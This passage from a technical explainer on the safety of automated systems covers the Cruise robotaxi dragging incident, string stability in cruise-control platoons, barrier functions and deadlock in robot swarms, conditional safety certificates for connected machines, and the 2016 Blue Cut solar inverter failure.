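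Staying still would also have spared her the dragging, so the robotaxi's movement caused this part of the harm under any reasonable baseline. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not be the least risky choice. The robotaxi had already stopped, then set off again to reach one. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move at all.

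California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems disrupted it, and Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 7 November because it could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. In a statement published in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles.

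Whether that is rare enough depends on the limit someone sets. The ALARP test is harder to pass, because the safer response would have done little more than block a lane, and Cruise had a software remedy within about five weeks. Engineers only had to allow for the possibility that, after any collision with a person, the person might be under the car. They did not need to predict a hit-and-run that threw a pedestrian into the next lane, a sequence of events that few engineers would have predicted and that Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical".

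## Platoons and swarms that organise themselves

The rules, filters and risk scores described so far each govern one machine, which treats everything else on the road as something to avoid. Many machines also work in groups. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each automatically follows the one ahead, and a swarm is a large group of usually simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours. Neither needs a central controller, and either can fail as a group even when every member behaves as its designers intended.

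### Order from local rules

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, made animated birds flock by giving each bird three rules. Drones can follow the same ones:

- Move away from neighbours that are too close.
- Match the speed and direction of nearby neighbours.
- Move towards the middle of the neighbours.

Suppose three drones fly in a line at 4, 6 and 8 m/s, and each can detect only the drones next to it. At each step, every drone changes its speed to the average of its own and its neighbours' speeds. They fly at 5, 6 and 7 m/s after one step and at 5.5, 6 and 6.5 m/s after two. Their speeds eventually converge on 6 m/s, although nobody assigned that speed.

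The first rule keeps the drones from colliding, but none of the three guarantees a useful flock. If a gust carries one drone out of sight of the others, it has no neighbours to match and flies on alone.

Cars can form an orderly line with an even simpler rule. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) uses a common version to model adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set time behind the one ahead:

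acceleration = k₁(s − η − t_h·v) + k₂(v_ahead − v)

Here, s is the gap, η the gap at a standstill, t_h the desired time gap and v the car's speed. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speed of the car ahead. Each car needs to measure only its own speed, the gap and the speed of the car ahead, yet a whole line of such cars can settle into even spacing at the same speed.

### String stability

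A platoon is string stable if a disturbance to the lead vehicle shrinks by the time it reaches the last one. If each follower amplifies a change of speed by 10%, the twentieth follower's change is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the leader's, so when the leader slows by 5 km/h, the twentieth follower slows by about 34 km/h. If each follower reduced the change by 10%, the twentieth would slow by about 0.6 km/h.

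Every car in an unstable platoon may keep a safe distance throughout, but the cars at the back still end up in stop-and-go traffic. Proving that each member of a group is safe therefore does not prove that the group is useful.

The gap rule shows where the amplification comes from. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls regularly with frequency ω, in radians per second. If the sensors have no delay, the follower multiplies the size of this wobble by

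√[(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁t_h + k₂)²ω²)]

This factor never exceeds one, at any frequency, if k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2. A sensor delay makes the requirement stricter.

Gunter and colleagues give an unstable example with t_h = 1.5 s and k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, which makes the left side of the condition only 1.05. A wobble that repeats every 21 seconds grows by 12% from each car to the next, while any that repeats more often than every 14 seconds or so shrinks. Lengthening the time gap to 2.4 s would make the line stable, but the cars would take up more road. Raising k₂ to 0.52 would also work, but each car would react more sharply to errors in its speed measurements.

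### Road tests of cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove set speed patterns while the test car followed it on cruise control, and the researchers fitted the gap rule to the recordings. All seven fitted models were string unstable.

To check this on the road, they drove seven identical cars in a line behind a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per follower. It reached 25 mph at the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off. The driver could take over, but a driverless car would need some other fallback. The test confirmed the result for only one model; the result for the other six rests on the fitted rule. Cars sold since 2018 may also behave differently.

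A string-unstable platoon can still damp some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable at both its shortest and its longest following distance, yet moderate-sized platoons of these cars still damped some disturbances in simulation. This happens because the gap rule, with the same settings, amplifies slow disturbances and shrinks quick ones.

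Radio links between cars can also help, because a follower can react before the car directly ahead slows. Gunter and colleagues cite road experiments in which connected cars achieved string stability, but no such system was on sale when they wrote.

### One car that calms the rest

Human drivers amplify disturbances too. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment on a ring road in which drivers only had to keep a safe distance. A stop-and-go wave appeared without any obstacle or bottleneck, and after about 90 seconds every car was regularly accelerating and braking. An automated car among them then smoothed the traffic. The wave returned when a person took back control of that car, which is good evidence that the automated car had caused the improvement.

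*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports three such experiments. In one, the wave had raised fuel consumption by 63.8% and cut traffic flow by 18.8% before the automated car acted.

| Experiment | Fall in speed variation | Change in traffic flow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.8% | +14.1% |
| B | 49.5% | +9.8% |
| C | 54.7% | −2.5% |

Experiment C shows that smoother traffic is not always faster. A ring road also has no junctions, and nobody can cut into the gap that a smoothing car leaves. Researchers later took 100 automated vehicles onto the I-24 motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced the oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. The motorway test is more realistic but less conclusive,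 because nobody can rerun the same traffic without the automated vehicle.

### Splitting the duty to avoid

Cars in a line mostly need to watch the car ahead, but robots on an open floor can meet from any direction. Engineers therefore give each pair of robots its own barrier function. For two round robots of radius r at positions p₁ and p₂, a common choice is

h = |p₁ − p₂|² − (2r)²

which reaches zero when they touch. Eight robots form 28 pairs and 1,024 robots form 523,776, so each robot usually considers only those within sensing range.

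The safety condition for a pair of robots depends on what both robots do. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that one robot cannot work out an action that satisfies this condition from local information alone. The usual solution is to split the condition in two, so that the pair is safe if each robot meets its own part.

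Suppose two carts approach head-on in a warehouse aisle, and the distance between them exceeds the required margin by h = 4 m. In this simplified example, the barrier limits the rate at which h shrinks to 0.5h per second, so the carts may approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, or 1 m/s each under an equal split. If one cart is heavily loaded and cannot immediately slow below 1.4 m/s, its filter has no permitted action. The pair could still be safe if the other cart slowed to 0.6 m/s, but the equal split does not require it to.

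Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, measured how often this happens. They simulated groups of 6 to 12 robots, each able to accelerate only in the direction it faced, and compared ways of dividing the duty. In fleets whose robots had motors of different strengths, the results were:

| Division of the duty | Control steps with no permitted action | Runs that broke a safety limit |
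|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By the robots' capabilities | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Recalculated at every step | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Dividing the duty by capability hardly helped, because a strong robot may already have several others to avoid. The third method finds the division that leaves the worst-placed robot with as much room as possible. It brings back some central control, since one computer must have every robot's state. Even then, 15% of its runs broke a limit. The robots were packed into a small square with crossing routes, so the rates would be lower in a typical warehouse.

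Another option is to copy how people share the duty. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) treats responsibility as how far each agent will depart from its desired behaviour, and aims to learn the shares from interactions. Shares learned from drivers would reflect how they behave, including how often others yield to aggressive drivers. Whether a machine should accept that division is the same question of duty that RSS leaves to regulators.

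### Deadlock

The two carts can also stay safe and satisfy the barrier condition forever without completing either delivery. If both can slow down and neither reverses, the distance between them beyond the required margin halves about every 1.4 seconds. After ten seconds they are less than 3 cm from the margin and almost stationary.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, define deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, no robot's controller is commanding it to move, and none has cleared the area where their paths cross. Their safety rule allows at most one robot at a time within a certain distance of the crossing point. That distance is the smallest of the robots' stopping distances plus a margin.

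Rostomyan and colleagues give the controller a table of preferences for each pair of robots to decide which goes first. If robot 1 should yield to robot 2, the controller's objective function favours lower acceleration for robot 1, so robot 1 begins to hold back before the safety limit forces it to. The order is a preference, so it can change if, for example, the favoured robot is far away. They also derive conditions on the preferences and on the robots' ordinary controllers that rule out deadlock for any number of robots. The proof covers identical robots in straight corridors under a central controller. The tests, including ones in which robots failed, were simulations.

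A simple priority rule is not always enough. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each must give way to the one on its right, all four wait. Robotaxis that stopped at dark traffic lights during a blackout in San Francisco also avoided collisions but helped block the streets.

### Barriers learned for whole groups

Barriers are hard to design by hand for robots with complicated motion and limited motors. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks together, one to estimate the barrier and one to control each robot. Both networks take in a graph that links a robot to the neighbours and obstacles it can sense, so they work with any number of neighbours. In most of the training, a state counted as safe only if the robots avoided collisions for the next 32 time steps.

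Under the accompanying theorem, a single valid barrier of this kind protects a group of any size. The theorem does not prove that the trained network is a valid barrier, and Zhang, So and colleagues concede that this may be impossible to verify.

Training used 8 robots, and tests used up to 1,024. The reported safety rate, meaning the share of robots that never collide, was over 80% for the largest groups. At a rate of 80%, about 200 robots in a group of 1,024 would collide. With more room, over 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision, even among 128 obstacles. On real hardware, six small drones swapped places 32 times without touching.

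As the simulated groups became more crowded, fewer robots reached their goals, because the controller could not resolve deadlocks. A rival method that rewarded robots for arriving got nearly all of them there, but with many more collisions. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, left obstacles out of its tests of larger groups because of the deadlocks.

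GCBF+ requires an existing controller that can steer a robot to its goal. The method in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by learning the task and the barrier together. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train drones that carry a load on cables. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends GCBF+ to fleets of different kinds of robot.

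| System | Robots in training | Largest simulated group | Safety rate | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | 8 | 1,024 | over 80% | up to 8 drones |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 to 5 | 8 | 76.2% with 5 drones | up to 6 drones per load |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | 128 | 98.9% with 128 robots | 5 wheeled robots |

These safety rates are not directly comparable. Choi and colleagues also count a drone as unsafe if it strays too far from its place above the load. Their drones fly among obstacles, while the 98.9% was measured on an open floor.

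In hardware tests, three drones delivered the load in all ten of Choi and colleagues' scenarios. That is encouraging, but a system that fails a quarter of its runs would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. A team of six once stopped half a metre short of its goal. In another test, a team of five and a team of three avoided each other while carrying separate loads through the same space. A central computer tracked all the drones and gave each one only the information it would have sensed itself, so these flights did not test independent sensing.

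### Checking a swarm

In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. Researchers often use the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together, as an example. Each robot drives straight ahead and counts the neighbours within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round, and once it has enough neighbours again it picks a random direction.

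A model checker would look for a sequence of moves that splits the swarm. With four robots and α = 1, such a sequence is easy to find. The robots form two pairs, which drift apart. Each robot still has one neighbour, so none turns back, and the swarm splits in two even though every robot has obeyed the rule.

Swarms are difficult to check because the number of possible states multiplies with each added robot. On a grid of 100 squares, with four directions and two modes (driving ahead or turning back), one robot has 800 possible states, three have 512 million and four have about 410 billion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes one line of research whose models closely match the robots' controllers, and reports that checking those models was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

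A coarser model counts how many robots are doing each thing. If a thousand robots can each be searching, carrying or waiting, there are only about 500,000 possible combinations of counts. With probabilities added, the model can estimate how often too many robots will be waiting. But it does not contain the robots' positions, so it cannot rule out a collision. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) noted that nobody had a clear way to link proofs about individual robots with proofs about the group.

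Parameterised model checking tries to prove a property for every group size at once. One technique is to find a cutoff, a group size beyond which adding members produces no new behaviour relevant to the property. Checking groups up to the cutoff then covers all larger groups. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) includes a method for swarms whose size is unknown at design time.

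Any such method is limited in what it can decide. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) covers robots that move around a ring with any number of locations. If the robots act in synchronised rounds, an algorithm can always determine whether they are safe, in the sense that they will avoid a forbidden arrangement. No algorithm can determine in every case whether they are useful, in the sense that they will reach a desired one.

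Platoons are easier to verify because each car responds mainly to the one ahead. Suppose a proof like the one for RSS shows that a follower never hits its leader as long as the leader brakes within a stated limit. If the follower also brakes within that limit, the same proof applies to the car behind it, and so to a line of any length. String stability extends in the same way, because if each identical car doesn't amplify disturbances from the car ahead, the whole line doesn't either.

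Joining a platoon is harder to verify because it depends on messages. Engineers can model each car's decisions as a program and each delay as a clock, then search every order of events for one in which a car steers into a gap before the gap has opened. If there is none, they have proved that the modelled decisions and timing prevent this error, but they still have to show that the real brakes and radios match the model.

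### The AERoS guidance

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for assuring emergent behaviour. They adapted it from guidance for machine-learning components. It has six stages:

1. Define the scope, including the hazards the swarm could cause.
2. Turn those hazards into measurable requirements for the whole swarm.
3. Decide what data and tests can show that the swarm meets them.
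4. Design the rules for individual robots that should produce the group behaviour.
5. Verify the group behaviour.
6. Deploy the swarm and test it in realistic conditions.

One example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. A robot that blocks an escape route endangers people without hitting anyone, so requirements about collisions are not enough. Another requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary after ten seconds, so in a swarm of 20, two robots deadlocked there for that long would break the rule even if both were safe. Other requirements limit robots to less than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest and assign each trained worker 5 to 20 robots to watch.

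Some of the numbers would be very hard to check. The swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and that rate must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. If the normal rate were close to one a day, detecting a 0.1% rise would take about eight million days of operation with the fault and as many without it. A fixed limit on collisions while the fault lasts would be easier to test.

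A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked nearly all of them in a simulated 4 m by 4 m room. They did not work through the whole process for the cloakroom. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) extended this work by checking such requirements with probabilistic model checking, simulation and real robots. These methods can correct one another. For example, a model may leave out wheel slip that shows up on a real robot, and a few hours of testing with real robots may miss a rare sequence of events that a model checker finds.

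### Lost messages and bad members

Choi and colleagues tested their trained drones with missing messages. In simulations with five drones, the safety rate fell from 76.2% to 72.4% when 2% of messages were lost and to 61.4% when 5% were lost. Sensor errors lowered the rate more, to 52.6% when the distance readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm.

Platoons that rely on radio to drive close together are also vulnerable to radio failure. Cars 10 m apart at 25 m/s have a time gap of 0.4 s. If the radio fails and a car needs a gap of 1.5 s to follow safely using only its own sensors, it must drop back 27.5 m. Driving 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, it takes about 14 seconds to do so, and it is too close for that whole time.

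Swarms often cope well when a member fails completely. The 2018 survey cites work by Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini, who attributed the alpha algorithm's robustness to its many simple robots acting in parallel, with no central point of failure. A partial failure can be worse. If a robot's wheels stop but its radio still works, its neighbours continue to count it, and it can hold part of the swarm in place.

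The equal split fails if one member does not cooperate. Suppose one of the carts in the aisle keeps coming at 2 m/s. The other follows its half of the rule and slows from 1 m/s towards a stop, but the required margin is gone in about 1.6 seconds. To stay safe, it would have to do all the avoiding itself by stopping at once and then backing away at up to 2 m/s, and there may be something behind it.

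Treating every neighbour as uncooperative would avoid this but make the robots very cautious. Zhang, So and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method that could not tell cooperative robots from obstacles. Their own drones avoided another drone that a person moved about arbitrarily on a tripod, but deliberate pursuit would be a harder test. An attacker also may not need to break any rule. In the unstable platoon described earlier, a lead car driving legally would disrupt the traffic behind it by gently varying its speed every 21 seconds.

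### Mixed fleets and policies that keep learning

In a platoon of cars from different makers, each car multiplies a disturbance by its own factor. Ten cars that each amplify it by 10% make it 2.6 times larger, and an eleventh, well-designed car would have to reduce it by 61% to compensate. A maker therefore cannot guarantee string stability for a mixed platoon by testing only its own cars.

Some types of robot can slide sideways to avoid a collision, while others have to drive forward to turn. Kim and colleagues describe each robot by how much it could change its velocity in every direction over the next moment, and give this description to the networks that control the robots around it. They tested the networks with types of robot that were absent from training. The average safety rate was 98.2% for robots that could only drive forward, but 86.1% for car-like robots when the training had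 included nothing that steered like a car. Networks that used only a label for each type did far worse, so the descriptions help, but they do not replace training on similar machines. The descriptions also have to be accurate, which in a mixed fleet would depend on every manufacturer.

Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, argue that a machine deployed among unknown systems will inevitably face situations that nobody designed it for. They propose that machines learn models of one another's abilities and behaviour. These models could help a machine adapt, but its behaviour would then depend on which machines it had encountered.

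GCBF+ trains its networks to satisfy the barrier condition on the assumption that every robot uses the same policy. If a warehouse updates only half its robots, that assumption no longer holds, and the mixed fleet may be unsafe even if each version is safe in a fleet of its own.

Policies that keep learning alongside one another could become unsafe, even if each responds reasonably to the others' past behaviour. Suppose two carts share a crossing, and each learns that the other usually gives way. If both stop slowing down there at the same time, they may enter the crossing together.

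AERoS does not cover this case because it leaves out learning by individual robots. The simplest precaution is to freeze the policies and update the whole fleet together. If that is impossible, engineers have to test every combination of versions that may meet. Five versions make 15 different pairs and 35 different groups of three, if robots in a group can share a version.

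## Networks of devices that join and change while running

A warehouse fleet usually has one owner, who decides which carts join it and when to update them. In a home, hospital, factory or power grid, people add, remove and update devices from many makers, who may know nothing about one another's products. Engineers call such a network open. The full set of devices never exists at design time, so nobody can test or certify the whole network in advance. Established safety methods assume complete knowledge, which *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) considered not yet possible for open systems.

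Certifying each device separately does not solve the problem, because safe systems do not automatically make a safe whole, as Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*. The devices would also have to check their joint behaviour themselves when they connect, because no engineer assembles them. Rueß calls this self-integration and lists making it trustworthy among the field's urgent challenges.

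### Two rules and a front door

Suppose a house runs two automatic rules from different companies:

- At 5 pm, run the heater until the living room reaches 21 °C.
- If the hall reaches 40 °C, treat it as a fire and unlock the front door.

One morning the owner moves the heater into the hall, shuts the living-room door and goes out. At 5 pm the hall is at 16 °C, and the heater warms it by 1 °C every two minutes. The living room stays cold, so the heater keeps running. At 5:48 pm the hall reaches 40 °C and the front door unlocks while nobody is home.

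Both devices worked as designed. They exchanged no messages and were connected only through the air in the hall, so an inspection of the network traffic would not have found the link. To find such a conflict in advance, a program needs to know what triggers each rule and how each action changes the surroundings. It can then match an action that raises the temperature with a rule that responds to heat. A house with 30 rules has 870 possible ways for one rule to trigger another and 24,360 possible chains of three. A computer can check all of these quickly, but the program will also flag the heater and the lock in houses where they are at opposite ends.

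The lock company could require smoke as well as heat before the door unlocks. The heater alone would then not unlock the door, but if the smoke detector were broken, the door would stay locked in a real fire. Neither a locked door nor an unlocked one is safe in every situation.

If a language model runs the house, there may be no fixed list of rules to check, because the model can choose new actions for each request. The system then has to check each action when the model proposes it, as a safety filter does, and the check still requires information about how a heater affects a hall.

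Traffic contains a similar loop on a larger scale. Sztipanovits, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Science of design for societal-scale cyber-physical systems*, describe how a routing app measures congestion and redirects drivers, which changes the congestion it measures next. Drivers save time, but the app may send them through quiet neighbourhoods, where residents face more noise, pollution and risk of accidents. This can happen even when every car and app works correctly.

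### Certificates with conditions

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, developed a way to do most of the safety work in advance, so that the devices only have to check what can't be known until they are running. In a *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert, an inspector vouches for a set of guarantees, each of which holds only under stated conditions, instead of vouching for the product as it stands, as in an ordinary certificate. A condition may be a *demand*, which another device must satisfy with a guarantee of its own, or *runtime evidence*, such as a location or temperature that the devices can check during operation.

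*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using the example of a tractor and a round baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is big enough, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. If the tractor then starts moving by itself, it could kill a bystander.

The baler's maker cannot know how well every tractor prevents this. When Schneider, Trapp and colleagues wrote, manufacturers allowed such automation only for specific pairs of machines they had analysed together. Twenty tractor models and 30 baler models would make 600 pairs. Adding ten models of an optional hay scanner would make 6,000 three-machine combinations.

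ISO 25119, the safety standard for farm machinery, grades how dependable a safety function must be. In the example, preventing an unwanted start requires level d near houses, where people are exposed to the danger for 1% to 10% of the operating time. The less strict level c is enough in remote fields, where the figure is 0.1% to 1%. The steps below use the paper's three levels of automation, with an invented certificate for the tractor:

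1. The tractor's maker shows that the tractor will not start by itself. The guarantee is at level d if both speed sensors work and at level c if only one does.
2. The baler's maker analyses the hazards of the whole baling job and defines three guarantees. Full automation anywhere demands level d from the tractor. Full automation away from houses demands level c, plus evidence of the location from satellite positioning and a map. Limited automation, without automatic steering or starting, demands nothing.
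3. Independent experts check both safety arguments before the machines go on sale.
4. When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor evaluates its own conditions and sends its guarantee to the baler. In a larger network, the evaluation likewise starts with the devices that depend on no others.
5. The baler combines the tractor's guarantee with the evidence about location and selects the best of its own guarantees whose conditions hold.

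| Tractor's guarantee | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level d | Anywhere | Full automation |
| Level c | Away from houses | Full automation |
| Level c | Near houses | Limited automation |
| None | Anywhere | Limited automation |

If a speed sensor fails while the machines are working beside a village, the tractor's guarantee drops to level c and the baler switches to limited automation. The same failure in a remote field changes neither the guarantee nor the baler's automation.

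The evaluation takes only a few "and" and "or" operations, but people must agree on a good deal beforehand. For example, both makers must mean the same thing by a guarantee against unwanted starts. Lindhout and Reniers (2025), in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors*, reviewed 190 sources on connected systems in industry and healthcare. They counted 42 relevant standards but still found gaps, overlaps and conflicts. The evidence about location must also be dependable, since a wrong map could allow full automation beside a playground. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues assume that engineers can achieve this.

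Someone also has to be responsible for the combined system. In the farming example, manufacturers agree that this is the maker of the controlling application, which is the baling software. In a network where no device controls the others, Schneider, Reich and colleagues propose that one system take charge for the duration of each joint task, such as a platoon or an overtaking manoeuvre. Some networks also have little time for checks. A farmer can wait while a tractor and baler check each other, but cars approaching a junction cannot stop to do so.

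Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, describes ConSerts as accessible so far mainly through scientific publications. This suggests experience with them in commercial products is limited.

### Managing risk as devices change

A weaker guarantee matters more in some situations than in others. Schneider, Reich and colleagues therefore have the system assess, while it is running, what each device can still do and how dangerous the situation is, and adjust its behaviour to both. They suggest, for example, that a car could update its RSS settings as conditions change. In the earlier worked example, a car at 72 km/h that could brake at 4 m/s² needed a gap of 43 m. If it can now brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 62 m. Without current information about the brakes, its designers would have to require 62 m all the time.

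The software that estimates risk may itself use machine learning. Schneider, Reich and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models can be as dependable as conventional safety software, so they give final responsibility to a simple conventional layer, which should rarely have to act.

Hospitals urgently need this kind of risk management. After surgery, a patient may press a button to make a pump release an opioid painkiller into a vein. The drug's main side effect is weakened breathing. *A Dynamic Risk Assessment Approach For Cooperative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leite Júnior, 2021) reports that overdoses from infusion pumps appeared five times in seven years on an annual American list of the ten worst health technology hazards. An overdose can happen when staff program the pump wrongly or a relative presses the button for a sleeping patient.

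A supervising computer can stop the pump if other devices detect trouble, but the available devices vary. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, while a respiration monitor measures breathing directly. Leite Júnior built one risk model for each device alone and another for both together. If a nurse disconnects the oximeter, the supervisor switches to the model that uses only the respiration monitor. Leite, Schneider and Adler (2019) had earlier also covered replacing a sensor with a less or more dependable one of the same type. Both projects tested their methods on simulated patients, so their results provide little evidence of how nurses would respond to the alarms on a busy ward.

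The connection between the devices can fail too. A research summary on CPS-VO, a website about systems that combine computing with physical processes, mentions a medical design that stays safe when the network goes down. For example, the supervisor could renew the pump's permission every 30 seconds. If the connection broke, the pump would stop within 30 seconds without a command. The patient might be in pain until a nurse arrived, but would not get an overdose. The same design would be dangerous for a drug that keeps up blood pressure, because stopping it suddenly can kill the patient.

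### Agents that certify their own group

In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that certificates written in advance, such as ConSerts, work only if someone can foresee every arrangement of the devices. They propose going further by giving each machine a software agent that monitors its condition, diagnoses faults and exchanges the results with other agents. Together, the agents assess whether the current arrangement is safe, even if the design has changed since the machines entered service.

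Kabir and Papadopoulos demonstrated this on a model of a factory cell with three robots. One robot drills a hole, another inserts a screw and a third tightens it. Each robot can do any of the three jobs if the necessary tool works. The agents' combined model has three possible outputs: continue, rearrange the jobs, or stop. If the drilling robot's drill breaks, for example, that robot can swap jobs with the tightening robot. If two robots can only tighten, no arrangement works and the cell must stop. The model gave the expected answer in all six reported tests.

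The example is too small to support their main claim. Each robot has eight possible states, from no working tools to all three, which makes 512 combinations. Some division of the jobs works in 247 of these, and the cell must stop in the other 265. An engineer could list every case in advance, so the tests do not show that the agents can certify an arrangement nobody foresaw. The model's only safety requirement is that the cell can drill, insert and tighten in the right order, so a cell could meet it and still injure a worker.

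### The same mistake in many devices

Networks often rely on spare devices to cover for failed ones, which works only if the devices fail independently. When one cause disables many units, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Before relying on two services as backups for each other, devices can trace everything each service depends on and look for a common element. This would reveal a shared power supply, but it might miss the same wrong setting in two separate devices.

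Suppose 700 solar inverters each supply 1 MW, and each has a 1% chance of switching off when a power line develops a fault. If they fail independently, the average loss is 7 MW per fault, and the loss exceeds 20 MW in fewer than one in 50,000 faults. If they all contain the same flawed logic and receive the same signal, the average loss is still 7 MW, but one fault in 100 switches off all 700 MW.

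On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage power lines. The main account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. At 11:45 am a fault occurred between two conductors of a 500,000-volt line. Protective equipment cleared it in about 42 milliseconds without cutting any solar plant off from the grid, but solar output still fell by 1,178 MW. The investigation covered 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018).

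An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that matches the grid. About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that wrongly measured the grid's frequency as below 57 Hz and switched off. The grid normally runs at 60 Hz, and its frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz that day. About another 450 MW came from inverters that paused because the voltage was too low. About 100 MW shut down on overcurrent protection for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

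The line fault caused the frequency error by abruptly shifting the wave of the alternating current. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 milliseconds at 57 Hz, so a device that timed a single cycle would register a shift of less than a millisecond as a severe drop in frequency. The inverters had to switch off within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one full cycle.

The inverters followed fixed logic rather than learned behaviour, and they did not coordinate with one another. Many switched off together because the same disturbance reached units with the same settings. Those settings came from a misunderstanding of NERC's standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less. Manufacturers believed this required their inverters to disconnect at once. NERC concluded that it should consider clarifying that the standard allowed them to disconnect but did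 not require it. An inspector who read the standard as the manufacturers did would have approved all of these inverters.

The grid's frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But once grid operators knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they disconnect for low frequency, about 120 times the length of the fault.

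That remedy did not address the inverters that paused for low voltage. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop pausing, and some other makers had gone out of business. Large losses of solar output continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes one caused by the Canyon 2 Fire in October 2017. In May 2021, a fault in Texas cut solar output by more than 1,100 MW, affecting plants up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021).

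Machines that run copies of one learned policy can all fail in the same way at the same time. This complicates the advice to update a whole warehouse fleet at once, because any new mistake reaches every cart on the same day. An operator could first try the new version on a small, separate group of carts. This would reveal common mistakes but might miss one that occurs only under rare conditions, such as a line fault.

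### Interactions nobody foresaw

Kabir and Papadopoulos's objection to ConSerts applies to the house with the unlocked door. The heater's certificate could guarantee that it switches off at the right living-room temperature, and the lock's certificate could require an accurate hall thermometer. Every condition would be met, and the door would still unlock. A certificate would prevent this only if someone had thought to require that no other device heat the hall. Schneider, Reich and colleagues accept that the method divides the unknown into "foreseen variants".

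They propose to keep checking during operation, with simpler protection as a backup. *ACCESS* (2024) similarly proposes software that continually re-evaluates the argument that a system is safe. The software only reports whether the argument still holds, and the system itself uses the result to return to a safe state.

Such checks can detect harm from unforeseen causes if they test for the harm itself. In the house, a monitor could warn the owner whenever the door unlocks with nobody home and no smoke. It would work whether the cause was a heater, strong sunlight or a faulty thermometer, but it could not detect a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

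Fallback modes also reduce the need for foresight. The baler's limited automation places no requirements on the tractor, so it works even with a model that the baler's maker has never seen. But a fallback that is safe for one device can be dangerous when many devices use it at once. In the Blue Cut disturbance, for example, the inverters' own protective response was to switch off.

Engineers can test for that danger without predicting its trigger by assuming that every device that might fall back does so at once. NERC's task force did this in a simulation of California with a large amount of solar power. A single line fault could lower the voltage enough to make about 7,200 MW of inverters pause. The task force concluded that the inverters should return to full output within five seconds, to leave a margin before the grid automatically began cutting off customers.

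## What formal verification can prove about learning systems

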